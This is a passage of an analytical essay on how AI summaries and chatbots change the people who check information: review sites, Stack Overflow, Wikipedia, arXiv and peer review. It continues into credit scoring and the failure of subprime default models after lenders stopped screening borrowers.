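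The proposed explanation for the fall is that the summary substitutes for new reviews, since a guest who sees that it already mentions the thin walls has less reason to mention them. In line with this, reviews fell by about 21% where the summary was easy to read and 14% where it was harder, and by 22% where it drew on many reviews and 13% where it drew on few. The loss was therefore greatest at hotels where one more review would have added least. But experienced reviewers cut back more than inexperienced ones, and unprompted reviews fell more than solicited ones, so the network lost contributions from some of its most willing reviewers.

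Complaints fell faster than other reviews after the launch, but most of the missing reviews were probably not complaints. Cheng and colleagues report that the loss came mainly from strongly negative reviews, particularly at lower-status hotels, but the share of negative reviews fell by only 1.2 percentage points. If 15 in every 100 reviews had been negative before the launch, about 4 of the 18 missing reviews would have been negative. Negative reviews would have fallen by a quarter and the rest by a sixth. The negative share fell by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars and hardly changed at better hotels.

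A second explanation is that the guests who kept writing reviews imitated the summary, which is usually positive and general. Cheng and colleagues call this a learning effect. Reviews did move closer to the summaries in topic, tone, length and readability, and their wording became less concrete. If reviewers are imitating the summaries, later summaries would be based partly on reviews shaped by earlier ones, and the reviews would be less independent of each other. Cheng and colleagues attribute the imitation mainly to inexperienced reviewers, but the estimates for topic were nearly the same for experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

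### Fewer bad stays or fewer complaints

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (2025), by the same four researchers, gives a more favourable account of the higher ratings. It argues that summaries help travellers choose hotels that suit them, so fewer people have a bad stay. The effect was stronger at hotels that travellers had been less sure about, and ratings improved for rooms, value, noise and service. The paper also reports that guests did not imitate the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the learning effect in the researchers' other paper.

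A drop in complaints is a good sign if guests are choosing better hotels, but not if dissatisfied guests have stopped writing reviews. Ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because guests who don't write reviews leave no ratings. The timing suggests that at least some dissatisfied guests did stop writing. Many guests who could have written a review in the first weeks had probably booked before the summaries appeared, so the summaries could have discouraged them from writing but couldn't have improved their choice of hotel.

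The three-month window is too short to show whether reviewers return once the novelty wears off, or whether the loss grows as summaries become familiar. Expedia controls only for changes that affect both sites. If TripAdvisor had altered how it asked guests for reviews in the same months, the estimated effect of the summaries would have included the result of that change.

Later studies do not consistently find a fall in the number of reviews. *Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) found that AI summaries increased the number of reviews of women's sweaters on Amazon and did not significantly change ratings. The increase was larger where information was controversial, perhaps because a dispute gives other customers something to add. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Su and colleagues that also found an increase.

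Reviewers sometimes try to add what a summary lacks instead of imitating it. *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on two large Chinese travel sites. When a site summarised only text, a larger share of reviews included pictures, and reviews without pictures contained more new material. When a site summarised both text and pictures, more people wrote text-only reviews, and the pictures that others posted were more novel. If this is typical, a summary could make the remaining reviews more useful by discouraging repetition.

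These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because hotels and sweaters differ in many ways, as do the sites. The number of reviews could also rise even as buyers become less willing to write them. If a summary increases sales by 10% and reduces the share of buyers who leave a review by 5%, the number of reviews still rises by 4.5%.

### Buying more and reading less

AI summaries seem to increase sales. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on Trip.com, a travel site. The summaries raised purchase rates, and customers spent less effort on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. This benefits travellers, who can quickly rule out a noisy hotel and use the time to consider others. Summaries and human reviews also complemented each other in increasing sales, and summaries that added something new increased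 orders the most.

*How AI-Generated Summaries of Reviews are Reshaping E-Commerce With Competing Retailers?* (2025) presents an economic model in which fully trusted summaries can benefit society as a whole but leave consumers worse off because prices rise.

If fewer people read the reviews, fewer can notice when a summary misrepresents them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge products when they read both the summary and reviews. The study asked 278 US adults to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product.

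A summary shown before the reviews moved participants' attitudes by about 0.9 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 when it was shown afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two disagreed, participants moved further towards the reviews than towards the summary, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even in some cases where the summary had moved them more.

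Sites generally show the summary first, where it has the most influence. The reviews can correct it only for people who read them. The experiment showed both to everyone, whereas Trip.com's customers could skip the reviews. Unfavourable summaries also influenced people more than favourable ones did, so a summary that omits a serious fault leaves out the kind of information most likely to change a reader's mind.

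The way summaries are designed might bring some readers back to the underlying reviews. Wang, Xu and Liao (2025) found in *How Online Reviews Should Be Summarized via AI to Facilitate Review Reading* that summaries which helped shoppers imagine using a product also made the reviews easier for them to read.

### Reviews written by AI

Amazon's purchase rule makes it expensive to attack a competitor, because the attacker has to buy the competitor's product. Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, accepts both verified reviews, which are tied to a confirmed transaction, and unverified ones. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for AI-written fakes among 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. They compared unverified reviews with verified ones, the control group, in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases.

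In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the shift and also set off short bursts of reviewing. The shift was concentrated among the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms used AI to attack competitors.

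The effect was modest, and it doesn't show how many reviews AI wrote overall. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and if its filters catch self-praise more easily than attacks, the remaining fakes will look unusually hostile. Some of the added complaints might also be genuine, from unhappy customers who found it easier to write with a better chatbot, though ordinary customers seem unlikely to respond within days of a release.

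Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, found that Yelp and Amazon reviews flagged as AI-written by detection software received fewer votes as useful or helpful. In an experiment, participants rated the same reviews lower when told that AI had written them. When told that a person had written them, they rated AI-written and human-written reviews about equally. Readers therefore penalised reviews only when they suspected that AI had written them.

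A second experiment suggests that readers worried mainly that nobody had visited the restaurant or used the product. Participants penalised AI-edited reviews less than AI-written ones, and both penalties largely disappeared when the researchers described the reviews as based on a verified in-person experience. On Yelp, suspected AI use had no measurable effect on votes for reviewers with the site's "Elite" badge, which Yelp staff award after an annual check.

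Knight and colleagues recommend that sites expand such badges, but a badge's usefulness depends on what the site checks. On Amazon, customers whom sellers refund for five-star reviews also have verified purchases, so a badge that confirmed only the purchase would reassure readers about some reviews they should distrust.

### Prompts for human reviewers

AI can also help people write reviews without generating any of the text. In April 2023 Yelp began showing restaurant reviewers the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance", each of which gets a tick once the reviewer has covered it. Wang, Liang and Wei compared 1.56 million reviews of 46,190 restaurants in seven US cities from 2022 and 2023, and checked the results against Google reviews of the same restaurants.

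As Yelp intended, the prompts led reviewers to write more about service and ambience, which they had tended to neglect, and reviews became 4.8% longer. But the number of reviews fell by 2.5%, possibly because the checklist made reviewing feel like more work. The reviews were also harder to read and received 3.7% fewer helpful votes. Inexperienced reviewers added the most length and the most new topics, while helpful votes fell more for experienced reviewers, who already had their own way of writing.

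Wang, Liang and Wei suggest fuller prompts for novices and lighter ones for experienced reviewers. Helpful votes reflect what readers liked, so they do not show whether the longer reviews were less accurate or less complete. The prompts could also affect summaries made by Amazon's method. If every reviewer covers the same three topics, more genuine reviews will contain the extracted keywords and count towards the summary, which would reduce the influence of fake reviews. A problem outside those topics, such as a blocked fire exit, would still appear only if several people mentioned it.

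## Volunteer question-and-answer sites, Wikipedia and scientific peer review

A stranger can check code or an encyclopedia statement more easily than a hotel guest's complaint about thin walls, because anyone can run the code or look up the statement's source. Programmers, Wikipedia editors and scientists have built verification networks around this kind of checking.

On the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, users post competing answers to a question. Readers vote and comment on the answers, and the asker may mark one as accepted. Suppose an accepted answer shows how to look up a customer by pasting whatever the customer types straight into a database command. The code works, but another user comments that an attacker could type a command instead of a name and delete the records, and posts a safer version, so later readers see both. Votes and acceptance are only a rough guide. As Abdelaziz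 (2026) points out in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, acceptance shows approval, not correctness or security.

Wikipedia's editors must cite a published source for any statement that someone might challenge. The site keeps every earlier version of a page, so anyone who spots a bad edit can restore the version before it.

A scientific journal usually sends a manuscript to two or three referees, who judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Referees seldom repeat the experiment. If they miss an error, other scientists may discover it only when they try to replicate the result or build on it.

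### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault are programming sites whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. Mathematics and MathOverflow cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time.

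Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. Relative to the comparison sites, the fall averaged 15% over the period and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some posts away from the comparison sites too. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, with weak statistical evidence.

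The site has since lost almost all of its new questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses the site's public database to count 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 398,648 in 2024, 108,981 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. The July 2026 total of 1,442 is less than 1% of the monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014. The true fall is probably steeper, because these counts exclude deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

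AI accounts for only part of this decline. Weekly posts had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes AI as accelerating the decline and notes that a similar site, Yahoo Answers, closed in 2021. The method that produced the 25% estimate can't show how much of the later losses AI caused, because it needs unaffected sites for comparison, and none remain now that models are available in Russia and China and are good at mathematics.

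### Which questions disappeared

Early evidence suggested that ChatGPT replaced more than repetitive questions, which the network might have lost with little harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by 8% among first-time users, 22% among users with 11 to 100 earlier posts and 15% among those with more than 100. Experienced users cut back mainly on answers. But an earlier study by Burtch and colleagues found that newcomers' posts fell sharply, and votes don't measure whether the remaining questions had become harder.

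In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python into three levels of difficulty, after checking the model against human ratings. Over three years, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had plenty of material.

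These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions could still have fallen. Han and colleagues estimate that total questions across 30 languages ended up about 80% below the earlier trend. If the Python shares applied to all 30 languages, then for every 100 questions expected from the trend, including 15 advanced ones, people posted only 20, including 11 advanced ones. The raw counts suggest a much larger loss. People posted only 3% as many questions in December 2025 as in an average month in 2022, which would leave fewer than 2 of the 15 advanced questions. AI seems to have displaced most easy questions and many hard ones.

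Easy questions can also expose mistakes, though. When a beginner posts that an example in the official manual stopped working after an update, other readers learn that the manual is out of date. If the beginner gives the error message to a chatbot instead, the chatbot may fix the code while the manual stays wrong. None of these studies measured this loss, which would require counting how often a question led someone to correct an answer or a manual.

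Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped active Stack Overflow users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the following year, users who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, while those who had mostly asked questions posted more. The latter group's answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted them less often. The site's members were evidently still telling better answers from worse ones in 2023, but its regular experts were answering less often.

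Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site whose network has been thinning out, serves people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain, where a single bug can lose millions of dollars. Abdelaziz examined every question posted there over ten years.

| Year | Questions | Never answered | Median wait for a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 12% | 2.3 hours |
| 2021 | 7,488 | 25% | 4.5 hours |
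| 2022 | 8,316 | 18% | 3.4 hours |
| 2025 | 873 | 31% | 12.8 hours |

The number of questions fell to a tenth of its 2022 level, yet the remaining askers waited almost four times as long for answers. Fewer questions might have meant quicker answers if the experts had stayed. But the share of questions left unanswered had already doubled between 2016 and 2021, so part of the decline has causes other than AI.

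*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests that some of the reasoning may merely have moved to private chats and company wikis. Consistent with this, *Coding Alone?* found that on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, individual developers' output became less closely tied to their public reviews, comments and contacts with other projects. Even if no knowledge disappears, the move matters for verification. The user who warned about the unsafe database command could do so only because the answer was public. In a private chat, only the person asking could have objected, and they were asking because they did not know the answer.

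### Readers and editors on Wikipedia

The evidence of harm to Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that do not. After ChatGPT launched, the similar articles received fewer views than the others. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, particularly if they were new, but that result was inconclusive.

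*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it was not. Page views may have grown less where people could use ChatGPT, but the study found no effect on edits or the number of editors. It suggests this is because editing is more social than reading.

Any decline in editing might also come later than the decline in readership. An editor has to read a page to notice a mistake, and many editors presumably began as readers who noticed one. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers, which can copy a false statement but do not revert it. An 8% fall would probably do little harm to popular pages with many watchers, but more to obscure pages that only a few knowledgeable people visit.

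AI also helps some editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research in which language models made it easier for newcomers to start editing but raised the standard for contributions. Kim and colleagues describe an interview study in which experienced editors used AI to work on unfamiliar topics, while newcomers' AI-assisted edits broke the site's guidelines and were often reverted. Human checks still worked in that study, although each rejected edit took someone's time.

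### More papers for the same referees

Scientists have the opposite problem from Stack Overflow, because contributions are growing faster than people can check them. ArXiv is an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before any journal has reviewed them. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to the archive's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

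ArXiv's volunteer moderators check that a paper is relevant and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it, so these figures don't directly measure the number of papers per referee. Boboris reports that archives are receiving more submissions per author. If the growth came from new authors, journals could recruit them as referees, but when each author submits more papers, each also has to review more to do a fair share. If every paper had one author and needed three reviews, that share would be six reviews a year for someone who wrote two papers and 24 for someone who wrote eight.

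On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while the archive improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and delay other people's by days or weeks (quoted in 404 Media, Gault 2026). The archive had already stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to be endorsed by an established one, and announced one-year bans for submitting AI "slop".

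Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so a large group can get around it by taking turns.

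Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap, arguing that it makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have, when AI tools now let a researcher get from a question to a result in days. The cap does treat productive and careless laboratories alike, and rejected papers count towards it. But papers posted faster than anyone can read them would enlarge the archive without adding much that other scientists could rely on.

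### Referees who let AI do the reading

A referee can also hand a paper to a chatbot, regardless of how many papers need review. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, a January 2026 paper by You, Cao and Gurevych, cites a large analysis by Liang and colleagues (2024) that detected language-model text in peer reviews written after ChatGPT's release. Such an analysis can show that AI changed the wording of a review, but not whether the referee read the manuscript. Referees who read a paper closely and have AI tidy their notes still check it independently, unlike those who upload the manuscript and paste in the result.

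A review written with a model's help may look the same from outside as one written without it. If two of a paper's three referees rely on the same model, their errors are likely to be correlated. Authors can make this worse without cheating, by running that model on their own draft and fixing everything it flags. The model will then flag little when a referee uses it to review the paper.

AI reviews can also miss the faults that matter most. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* describes a controlled test by Dycke and Gurevych (2025) in which automatic review generators were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. Newer models may do better, but an editor would still need to test them this way, because fluent, timely reviews can hide the fact that nobody has checked the argument.

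### When claims outrun checking

You and colleagues put the problem of volume into a mathematical model. Papers arrive at rate R. A decisive check of one paper costs C, and the community can spend B on checks in the same period. The share of papers that get checked is

q = min(1, B/(R·C)).

C is the effort a check takes divided by its decisiveness, which ranges from 0 to 1. A five-hour check with a decisiveness of 0.5 therefore counts as ten hours. A long mathematical proof can take months to check, but the result is close to final.

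A checked paper gets a score equal to its true value. For the rest, referees rely on signs such as polish, fashionable phrasing or a small gain on a benchmark, which adds a random error. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value among the papers. The model then gives the correlation between scores and true value as

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²·r).

Suppose that the referees of a conference have 10,000 hours and that each decisive check takes ten.

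| Papers | Share checked | Correlation if r = 1 | Correlation if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

In a mature field, where papers differ little in true value, r is high and the same overload does more damage. The formula probably understates the effect, because it gives every submission a weighted average of the two kinds of score, while the paper describes each submission as either checked or unchecked. If only half the papers were checked, the square would disappear, and the correlation for 2,000 papers would be 0.82 instead of 0.89, or 0.58 instead of 0.71.

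The model's collapse concerns authors. Each author divides their effort between getting the result right, a share e, and making the paper look good. The reward is

f(e) + (1 − q)·γ·(1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on honest work, which rises more slowly as e grows, and γ is the return on polish when nobody checks. Honest effort falls to zero once (1 − q)·γ is at least f′(0), the return on the first bit of honest work. If that first bit earns 2 points per hour and unchecked polish earns 3, polish is worth 1.5 when half of the papers are checked, and authors still do some honest work. When only a quarter are checked, polish is worth 2.25, and they do none.

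This condition includes neither r nor the venue's past reputation. You et al. therefore regard prestige as a lagging indicator, because a conference can keep its good reputation after its authors have lost their reason to be careful.

They also argue that banning AI from peer review would fail. Referees who gave up AI would still receive papers written with it, so R would keep growing while B stayed the same, and q would fall towards zero. They propose using AI for the checks themselves. If a paper claims a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, a tool that imitates reviewers might produce praise for its novelty and complaints about missing citations. A better tool would rerun the experiment from different random starting points to test whether the gain persisted.

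### Whether human capacity is fixed

You et al. call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if human capacity stays fixed while claims and the ease of polishing them grow exponentially. But more papers alone would not cause collapse, which requires γ to exceed f′(0). If polish earned only 1 point per hour in the example, authors would do some honest work even if nobody checked anything. AI writing tools may well raise γ, but AI that runs experiments and finds bugs also raises the return on honest work, which the model holds constant.

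The number of claims doesn't have to grow without limit, either. ArXiv's cap is meant to reduce R without using AI to judge papers, though its first month was not encouraging. A conference could also ask authors to name one main claim and explain how to test it, as You and colleagues recommend. Referees could then spend ten hours on the main claim instead of one hour on each of ten claims.

Referees can also choose which papers to check, whereas the model assumes random selection. An error in a paper that doctors use to set doses does more harm than one in a paper that nobody reads, so checking the most consequential tenth of papers could protect people better than checking a random half. But it is hard to know in advance which papers will matter, and choosing by citations or famous authors would reward the same signs that cause problems in the model. Random audits after acceptance avoid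 this problem, and even a low audit rate makes a fragile result riskier to publish.

Human capacity to check work can also grow. Institutions could pay for replications or give researchers credit for them, and AI can take over slow parts of a check, such as getting someone else's code to run. In mathematics, software that checks formal proofs can make some verification possible with very little effort. You et al. accept all this, since the purpose of their proposal is to raise B. Their case against refusing AI is strongest where checks are slow, few people are qualified to make them and papers keep arriving.

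Capacity can also shrink, contrary to the assumption that B is fixed. B counts decisive checks rather than completed reviews, so it falls when referees let a chatbot do the reading without verifying its output. If 300 of 1,000 referees with ten hours each did this, human capacity would fall from 10,000 hours to 7,000. A conference with 1,000 papers that each take ten hours to check would then have enough human time for only 70% of them, even with no extra submissions and every review on time.

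## Credit scoring and the loss of local knowledge about borrowers

Lenders began replacing human informants with ratings and scores long before chatbots existed. They also record which borrowers fail to repay, so researchers can test a lender's judgments, which they can rarely do with a hotel review or a referee's report. The best-studied failure, in US subprime mortgages before 2008, had several causes, and researchers disagree about how far it shows that lenders had stopped looking closely at borrowers.

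### From letters of reference to credit scores

In the early nineteenth century, American merchants who sold on credit judged buyers by personal acquaintance, word of mouth and letters of recommendation. *The Good Consumer* (Lauer, 2008), a history of American credit reporting, describes how these methods failed as merchants traded with more strangers. Almost anyone could get a letter through persistence or collusion, and the New York silk merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan lost heavily by trusting such letters.

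In 1841 Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency, which collected reports from correspondents around the country and sold access to subscribers. Most correspondents were local lawyers, who took no fee but received debt-collection business in return. The agency had just over 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s. They reported on each trader's character, experience and capital, and clerks copied the reports into ledgers and read them aloud to subscribers. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt on the history of credit rating, describes a free trial in which Tappan let merchants bring a list of their recent bad debts and check how each debtor had stood in the ledgers at the time of the sale. The trial could show that the reports would have prevented losses, but not how many sound customers merchants would have turned away because of them.

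The reports were full of soft information, which is hard to record or pass on, and distant readers struggled to use it. In 1850 a correspondent wrote that a Philadelphia paper dealer had a poor reputation as a man but would no doubt pay his debts. Another report recommended a French leather dealer's son, who went out of business two years later and reportedly fled to Strasbourg. Critics also complained of incompetent lawyers and private grudges. According to History News Network's *Where Did Credit Reporting Come From*, correspondents judged people partly by race and gender.

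The agency was also worse than neighbours at letting the accused reply, which is part of verification. It kept reports confidential and hid its correspondents' names, so a trader who suspected a false report could do little except sue for libel. When two Ohio merchants did so in 1851, the head of the agency went to jail for twenty days rather than identify his informants.

Ratings made the reports easier to use. The rival Bradstreet agency published a book of numerical ratings in 1857, and Tappan's successors followed in 1859. From 1864 their book rated each trader's capital separately from their general credit, which was meant to cover character and ability too. But Lauer found that Robert Dun, who ran the agency, told his New York office to keep the two ratings close together. In practice, then, a trader's wealth largely determined their general credit rating.

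Consumer credit moved from local files to national scores much later. In the 1960s the United States had more than 2,000 credit bureaus. Larger firms bought and computerised many of them, and three major bureaus remain. Lenders were slow to give up their own assessments of character, but since the mid-1990s most US mortgage lenders have used the FICO score. The score uses a person's credit history, but not their income or assets, to estimate how likely they are to miss payments or go bankrupt within two years.

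### What scores improved and what they left out

Credit scores were good at identifying risky borrowers. *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, by Bubb and Kaufman, quotes research from the 1990s by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In that research, borrowers with FICO scores of 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

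Scores also let lenders serve people they would never meet, without paying for an interview. Borrowers whom the local lawyer disliked would have had good reason to prefer a score to his opinion. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) cites a finding that highly automated mortgage lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) cites studies which found that automated lending reduced discrimination and gave more credit to high-risk borrowers without raising their chance of default.

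A credit score can't include facts that nobody recorded. A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that their employer is about to close, that they have income they can't document, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. These facts matter little for an applicant with an excellent record and a large deposit, but they can decide a doubtful case.

Losing this knowledge can hurt good borrowers as well as lenders. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on US mortgages in which local loan officers approved some borderline applicants because they knew the employers, industries and neighbourhoods involved. Lenders that used remote officers saved on wages but passed up thousands of profitable loans that were no riskier than the ones they made. Managers are unlikely to notice this mistake, because a lender's accounts show defaults but not the repayments that rejected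 applicants would have made.

### How a default model can mislead

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders stopped gathering soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of a borrower, because they began selling their loans. In securitisation, a lender sells loans to investors, who bear the losses if borrowers default. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house). They could not verify an officer's impression, so they would not pay extra for loans that an officer had vetted carefully.

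Suppose 100 people with the same low score apply for mortgages, and 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews everyone and rejects 20, of whom 16 would have defaulted and 4 would have repaid. The lender makes 80 loans, and 4 of them default. A statistical model fitted to these loans gives a default rate of 5% for people with this score. The lender then stops interviewing and approves everyone.

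| Applicants | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, with interviews | 80 | 4 | 5% | 5% |
| Low score, without interviews | 100 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| High score, no interviews in either period | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

The model fails because the 5% default rate applied only to people the officer had also approved. The applicants are no worse than before, and their scores are just as accurate. More data from the first period would not help, since all of it would come from borrowers who had passed an interview.

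This is an example of the Lucas critique. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Here the change is that the lender can sell its loans. If each interview costs $1,000 and each default costs $50,000, interviewing all 100 applicants costs $100,000 and prevents losses of $800,000. A lender that keeps every loan gains from the interviews even after losing the profit on four good borrowers. A lender that sells nine loans in ten, at a price that depends only on the score, avoids just $80,000 of losses, so it is better off without the interviews.

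In the model of Rajan and colleagues, investors realise that lenders have stopped screening borrowers, so they pay less for the loans, but real investors were taken by surprise. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predictions of default on loans without documentation by about 60%. The model therefore does more to explain why lenders stopped interviewing borrowers than why investors took so long to notice.

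### What happened to subprime loans

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on records of US subprime mortgages (loans to people with weaker credit) from 1997 to 2006. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%. All the loans in the study had been sold, but in the early years a lender could not count on selling any particular one.

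If loan officers use their own judgment, two people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio may pay different interest rates. Those two numbers accounted for about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders had come to set rates using only the information they reported to investors. They also report that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default.

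Improvements in the scores do not seem to explain why lenders relied on them more, because better scores should not have made a default model less accurate. Lenders also do not seem to have kept screening and knowingly accepted riskier people. If they had, they should have charged a wider range of rates to borrowers with the same score, but the range narrowed by about 7% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher ones.

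Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 on, the errors were also larger for borrowers who provided little documentation, about whom an interview would have revealed the most. The average score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006, so anyone watching only scores would have thought the loans were getting safer.

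As a check, the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000 using data from the preceding years, when lenders' incentives were much the same. The average prediction error was close to zero.

Falling house prices later in the decade also caused defaults. The table shows the average shortfall in the model's predictions, in percentage points, when the researchers refitted it with more recent loans and then also added the change in house prices over the next two years.

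| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted up to the previous year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed about two-fifths of the error, but a real lender could not have done so well, because the model for 2006 used two years of repayments on loans made in 2005, which nobody had seen yet in 2006. House prices account for much of the remaining error, but not for the errors on loans made before 2005, since prices were still rising in the two years after those loans were made. The final column shows the most error that lost soft information could explain in this test, and some of it may come from other changes in lending. The researchers inferred the loss of soft information from interest rates and defaults, without observing the information itself.

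Kiefer and Mayock found that default models can also fail when few lenders sell loans to private investors. They tested standard statistical models and machine learning on mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including years after the private market had collapsed. Both kinds of model quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in the economy, which alter how a borrower's characteristics relate to later events such as falling house prices. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made the standard models more stable but did little for the machine-learning method. A lender's model can therefore mispredict defaults even if its loan officers are as careful as ever.

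### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

Comparing nearly identical borrowers could separate the effect of lax screening from that of changes in the economy. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used a rule of thumb that people with FICO scores below 620 were poor risks. The paper argued that investors followed this rule, so lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower scored 621 rather than 619. Two such borrowers are almost equally creditworthy, so if those just above 620 defaulted more, the likely reason was that lenders had screened them less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

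The study covered more than a million home loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then sold. Among loans with little documentation, more than twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, against an average of 5%. The number of fully documented loans sold doubled at a score of 600, but default rates just above and below that score did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that careful screening matters most when a lender has few documents.

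Keys and colleagues also considered whether lenders might use 620 for reasons unrelated to resale. New Jersey and Georgia briefly had strict laws against predatory lending, which made loans harder to sell. The differences at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon afterwards, so Keys and colleagues concluded that resale caused the differences.

Bubb and Kaufman reply that lenders did have reasons of their own. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants who scored above 660 only a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae issued similar rules, and lenders that sold loans to either company had to follow them under their contracts. Both companies also built the cutoffs into their underwriting software, which lenders used even for loans they kept. An applicant at 620 was more likely than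 one at 619 to get an "approve" recommendation, which usually ended the review. Without that recommendation, the lender might gather more documents or interview the applicant in person.

A simple model in their paper shows how such a cutoff can produce a jump in defaults even if the lender keeps every loan. An investigation costs c for each dollar lent and identifies a share s of the people who would default. Let x be the share of people with a given score who would repay. The lender investigates them only if the expected saving exceeds the cost:

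(1 − x)·s > c, which means x < 1 − c/s.

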